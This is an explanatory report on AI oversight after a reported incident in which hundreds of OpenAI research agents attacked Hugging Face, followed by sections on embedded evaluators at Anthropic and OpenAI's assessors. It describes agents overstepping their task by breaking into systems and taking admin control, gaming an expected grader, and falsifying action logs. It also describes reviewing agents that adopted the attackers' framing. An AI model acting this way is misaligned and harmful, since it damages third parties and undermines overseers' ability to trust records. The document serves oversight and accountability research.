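OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs of trouble in May and the agents' later break-in into more of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

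OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, so the team paraphrased others. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the gaps marked in the text.

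The team also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The original plan allowed just two days at OpenAI's offices. On the first visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, OpenAI supplied part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. When the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full board, but the board arrived late on the last day. The team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited it back for 5 and 6 August.

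OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

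OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board and, on 15 and 16 August, provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This brought the total to about 1,300. This time the team found the exact source of 93 out of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. Without these checks, the report would have relied on less than a third of the activity, selected by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming and filling the gap, but the agreement does not appear to have required it to do so.

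The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. The team could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so it had to request data and rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

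### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the main message board during the period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

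The agents divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents for risky experiments, choosing those that had nearly used up their computing budgets. These experiments could ruin the recruits' chances of passing but might produce useful information for the group.

Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, but usually carried on. Among the few exceptions, one agent decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to manipulating a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Cotra, the METR investigator, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

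Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and Hugging Face's investigators had drawn a similar conclusion.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a forbidden way to produce the right answers. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them attacked a real company, largely to get past the check they expected.

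The evidence for this motive comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlap. Most agents were labeled as interested in both, so the early accounts were incomplete rather than wrong.

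### How OpenAI's report compares

OpenAI's technical report runs to 37 pages and the investigators' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers more of the company's own conduct. By 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board.

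Axios put these missed signals in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct came from OpenAI itself. The outside team did not have permission to investigate the company's response, so it could not say whether OpenAI's account was complete.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is that the main model had increasingly probed systems outside its task during one of its training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software in its customer products can reduce attempts to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Both claims may be right, but the outside investigation covered neither.

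The outside investigators added a much fuller account of how the agents worked together and why, and they measured how complete the evidence was. They also interpret the agents' motive differently from OpenAI, which still describes them in its report as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. The entries were small, obvious tests, and the two reports may describe different logs. The investigators could not raise the discrepancy in their report because they had not seen OpenAI's before publication. The discrepancy matters for later investigations because outsiders depend on these records to learn what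 happened. In October, METR argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

### AI agents read most of the evidence

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because most were extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

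Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to take on the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had described a malicious code change as something harmless, and the agent reviewing the transcript did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

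GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack it was helping to investigate. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

These problems affect some findings more than others. If an AI agent reports that an attacker did something, a person can look up the passage. A report that something almost never happened is much harder to check, because the AI may have overlooked other cases. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans therefore deserves less confidence. The team's first search for deception missed the falsified records entirely. The figure of 700 attackers also depends on an AI's classification, but given the volume of messages about the attack, the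 true number is unlikely to have been small.

Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI. More time would have helped, but the public and other developers would have waited longer for basic facts about a serious attack.

### METR's own standard

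On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

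METR thought a full investigation would need deep access and could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was narrower, and six of its seven questions closely matched those in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigation did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. The team could not run the model, so even with permission it would have struggled to determine whether the agents might do worse. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also note that the team lacked direct access to infrastructure data. They recommend that developers and evaluators agree on access in advance so that an investigation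 can begin quickly after a serious incident.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and a law requiring this if companies refuse. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. The reader's complaint is fair about the scope and the redaction right, but OpenAI gave the team considerably more data and time than it had first planned.

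### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR agreed to look into these incidents as well, but its publications list had no report on them as of 23 November.

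METR may still be working on the inquiry. Its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report don't replace an investigation of a particular attack. The public has no METR report on Anthropic's incidents to compare with the one on OpenAI's.

### California's lawsuit

METR and Redwood Research could not require OpenAI to change anything, but US states have more power. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. California subpoenaed the company in October, and state Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

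Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court had ruled on the allegations when the news reports appeared.

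Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the figure still bears on whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, a question the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

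The complaint also alleges that when the agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and cited the technical and independent reports as part of that effort. The independent report supports his claim that OpenAI shared a lot of information about its agents' behaviour. It does little to rebut the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, because the investigators had no permission to assess them.

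## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to negotiate access after the attack and then had six days on site. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI could have started at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such an arrangement on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. As Charnock and colleagues recount, he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but have much the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, documents and staff. He saw them as key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they announce.

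OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought safety was each company's own responsibility. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports him saying that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe. But outsiders would then have to take the company's word that its confidence is justified.

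Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic will instead show this information to evaluators, who will publish evidence and conclusions.

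### What METR can see and publish

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for three kinds:

- customer data
- information covered by legal privilege
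- details of the models' architecture, meaning how the networks are built

The first two exceptions could matter a great deal after an incident, because customer data may be the best record of how a model misbehaved in real use, and a company's lawyers often direct its internal investigation. The third exception probably matters less for most questions about risk, unless a new architecture changes how much of a model's reasoning people can read.

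METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes these terms from Anthropic's announcement.

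Anthropic seems to have moved some way toward the evaluators' position. Amodei had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* includes both accounts. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two sides were.

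The developers worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. The measures discussed included having a developer's staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. It is unclear whether METR accepted either. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews, and an observer from the company would be a serious obstacle to these. The worry about leaks is still reasonable, given that METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

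METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which Anthropic redacted heavily, gives some idea of how redactions may work in practice. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this project was separate from the embedded arrangement and had begun well before it. Its terms also gave Anthropic more freedom to redact, allowing it to remove any non-public information. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks that concerned METR.

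His argument is plausible, but it is strongest for the evidence that readers would most want to see. The narrower categories in the new agreement might not have made much difference either. In its October announcement, Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, and an explanation of faster research would probably need both. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing the evidence, but so far only METR has that access.

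### Three tiers of evaluators

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. In the third, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

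METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said that after the current review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. This could be a sensible way to build trust, but SecureBio is then seeking a higher tier from the company whose work it is judging, and needs that company's approval to publish criticism.

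The position of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is less clear. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty would lead a partnership to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's", but said many details were still unsettled. In October, it said its evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. Faculty's position therefore appears closer to SecureBio's than to METR's, though Anthropic had not publicly assigned it to a tier in either month's reports.

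### Seven questions about the design

Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations to Anthropic's arrangement with METR, as described in Anthropic's announcements and the press accounts.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
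|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security limits on those agents, and model alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices; no detailed list reported |
| How do they gather information? | The same systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work, with reasons given for any refusal | Roughly equal to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exceptions; no reported duty to explain other refusals |
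| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement; no end date reported |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Not reported |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Main access and publication terms announced; legal protection not reported |
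| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | METR will publish its assessments, with narrow redactions; no schedule reported |
| Who hears about serious findings? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time a government body | Not reported |

The three areas in the first row concern how a developer uses AI internally. Charnock and colleagues chose them because they are central to managing the risk from that use, seem possible to assess now, and are hard to examine from outside. They suggest that embedded evaluators could later check how well a developer protects its weights, or whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. Checking such promises would help Amodei's wider campaign, because companies have little reason to slow down if they can't tell whether their competitors are doing the same.

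The length of their stay affects what evaluators can find out. Evaluators with a fixed departure date may have to drop a surprising lead, and can't check whether a fix still works a few months later. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap, but don't consider them equivalent to continuous assessment. They also list unannounced assessments as an option. An embedded team could in principle examine a system on any working day without warning, provided it doesn't have to request access each time.

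By Gomez and colleagues' estimate, quarterly reports would come out about as often as major AI releases. Charnock and colleagues want each report to include the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could see the report first and remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. METR said its report on Anthropic would describe "the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications contained no report identified as the embedded team's.

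The most important gap may be in the last row. The recommendations would make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to the evaluators, and would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts, its plans for carrying them out and its progress. Anthropic may have agreed to some of this privately. Without such a procedure, METR's main recourse if Anthropic ignored a warning would be to publish it, which could be slow if the two had to agree on redactions first.

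### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to detect risks before they affect the public. The evaluators' daily work resembles the examiners' in some ways. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the biggest ones. The examiners read internal risk reports, question managers and check samples of loans. They then tell the bank which faults it must correct and later check that it has.

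But a bank can't refuse examiners. The federal statute that Charnock and colleagues cite lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If a bank doesn't correct a serious fault, the regulator can order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove the executives responsible. METR can ask questions and publish the answers. Nothing in the reported terms prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement, although doing so just after a critical report would be embarrassing.

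Nuclear power is an even closer comparison for access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They walk through the plant, watch operators in the control room, observe maintenance and read the company's records of equipment problems. Federal regulations require the company to give them free office space and the same immediate access that regular plant employees have. Plant staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. If the inspectors find a serious danger, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

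METR's employee-like access therefore resembles the access a nuclear inspector has by law, but Anthropic chose to grant it and decided what to exclude. METR has one advantage over bank examiners such as the OCC's, whose reports on individual banks are confidential. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds sensitive security details, which is closer to what Anthropic has promised.

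People who work alongside a company's staff for years may also start to share their point of view. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failings as a bank supervisor. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that the New York Fed's staff had been too deferential to banks and had pursued problems less forcefully as a result. Some interviewees described "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it supervises. This is good evidence of a problem because it comes from the supervisors themselves, but interviews at one institution can't show how much of the deference came from working closely with the banks.

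*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a better measure of leniency. US state and federal examiners take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, so differences in their ratings are unlikely to come from differences in the banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They seemed to be more lenient partly because they were more concerned about the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones, but it suggests that overseers can be lenient without being corrupt.

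METR's staff may face stronger pressures of this kind than bank examiners do. They come from the same small field as the people they assess, share many of their concerns, and need Anthropic's cooperation to do their jobs. The NRC tries to limit familiarity by moving resident inspectors to another plant, normally after no more than seven years. METR could rotate its team too, but few people have the necessary expertise, and those rotated out would take their knowledge of Anthropic's systems with them.

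### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Anthropic said METR would use its own funding for embedded work. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models, and says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

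David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern has some basis. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round. But this connection doesn't let Anthropic's managers reward METR for a favourable report. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once, and in November it disputed the company's claim about its own warning threshold.

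Accenture's ties to Anthropic are much more direct. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work because of its "importance and urgency", but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. The accounts of the deal don't specify how much of Anthropic's share will be Accenture's fee.

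Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture professionals to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging report on Claude could therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that when Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, it said Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. Warner told Reuters that evaluators are "only useful if people can trust what they report". Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but its commercial interest is still hard to reconcile with that standard.

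On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. It appears to set out the conditions that Charnock and colleagues attribute to the AI Evaluator Forum. Under the letter's conditions on independence, an evaluator should not:

- be owned or governed by a frontier developer
- have other significant business with one
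- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings

The letter also calls for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October.

METR appears to meet all three conditions on independence, while Accenture's work promoting Claude appears to break the second. The conditions suit some evaluators better than others, and would exclude most large consulting firms, which have the staff for this work but also sell AI services. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff had previously contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. But a rule can be right even if it benefits the people who favour it, and financial auditors have long faced limits on selling other services to the companies they audit.

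An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and no general law entitles METR to access at either company. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs an organisation that tests AI systems, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that lost access to Anthropic would lose little or no income from the company, but it could no longer do much of the work its donors support. A public right of access for qualified evaluators would address this dependence more directly than another rule about fees.

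### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, and he doesn't believe six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with training records, incident reports and test results while also trying to design their own tests. He has seen small teams audit large computer systems, find real faults in the parts they had time to reach, and leave clients with too much confidence in the rest. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and in the same article John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls METR's access "the best news I've seen all week".

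A very small team can still find important faults. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks stress-testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee ran a similar test at OpenAI, published in October. Both exercises uncovered previously unknown weaknesses. Team size matters more when the team reports that it has found nothing. Six people can establish that a particular alarm doesn't work by examining it, but to conclude that Anthropic has no serious hidden problem, they would need to know how much of the company they had covered. The investigators at OpenAI faced the same difficulty until they checked how complete their transcripts were.

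More examiners would not guarantee success either. In 2012, the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, ten times as many people as METR has at Anthropic, and the law backed them. They still missed the risk in complex derivatives trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information from the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up on warning signs in reports it did receive.

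For now, METR could best use six people by choosing a few questions, such as whether Anthropic's monitors cover its most powerful internal agents, and stating clearly what it left out. Krell wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and says its partnership with Accenture isn't exclusive. Faculty had about 400 employees when Accenture agreed to buy it, so it could probably supply far more people than METR. But they would work for a company that also earns money from Claude.

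## OpenAI's outside assessors and the dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's promise on the day it appeared, 12 September 2026, by saying that OpenAI would also expand access for outside evaluators, which he described as "employee-like", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI announced its first agreements two months later. By then it had dismissed three safety researchers, including its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

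### Outside testing before the pledge

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. Its *strengthening safety with external testing*, from November 2025, describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to judge a particular ability. For GPT-5, these teams tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work or attack computer networks. Such tests can show what a model can do, but little about how OpenAI monitors the models its own staff use.

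OpenAI also had a say in what some testers published. METR noted in June 2026 that its post needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. By contrast, no developer had the right to approve the conclusions of METR's four-company risk report earlier that year.

A pilot that summer gave outsiders much more access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report on weaknesses in its internal monitoring and published only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.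 OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Altman's pledge therefore raised expectations that evaluators would routinely get deep access and, presumably, that they could tell the public more about what they found.

### The dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began an internal investigation into who had leaked the information.

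The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security team questioned several employees, including Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and has since joined METR. Some of the three had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

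OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. After they published a letter about their dismissal, it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the full statement. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns.

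The researchers describe three somewhat different conversations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
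- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had needed the inbox for earlier work and had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year before. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately.

Much of this is undisputed. OpenAI acknowledges that its case rested partly on the use of Signal, which it says it had not approved for this purpose. Korbak doesn't deny using disappearing messages, which he calls basic security practice. OpenAI also says it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so it is unclear what she is supposed to have done wrong.

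OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether any secrets got out and why the company fired them. Balesni had written a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that prevent people from reading a model's reasoning. He says he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. The letter also says he took care to remove sensitive details, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three deny having been the source of the Astra article, as Khushi reported in *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, and so does Greenblatt.

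Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether the dismissals were justified. A company that thinks its designs have leaked has good reason to investigate, and deleted messages may have made it harder for the researchers to clear themselves. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company found a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details.

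Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI does not dismiss people simply for wanting more caution. Wang had signed a July letter calling for slower AI development, but so had nearly 400 other OpenAI employees by the researchers' own count, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI could still have judged three prominent critics more harshly than others. Balesni himself suggested a less sinister possibility, that tired and paranoid people had run the investigation badly, and said part of him hoped this was true.

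### Why evaluators need staff to talk

The dismissals could weaken outside oversight even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots." An evaluator can request the records of a training run, but may not know that a run went strangely unless an engineer who worked on it tells them. Staff can also explain why a test exists, which results surprised them and what they would examine with more time.

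Wang said after her dismissal that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, so it can't show how many employees feel this way. But the fear would be understandable, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe and may avoid them all. Whistleblower law probably wouldn't reassure someone who only wants to mention that a test seems badly designed.

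The researchers' letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. It also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thought clear rules for staff would be an early test of whether it did.

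### The four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls "assessors". Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal activity.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
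|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | How good and complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What does a model's internal activity reveal during training? |
| Team | Six people | Not reported | Size not reported; OpenAI approves members | Interpretability researchers; number not reported |
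| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, from early December | Not reported |
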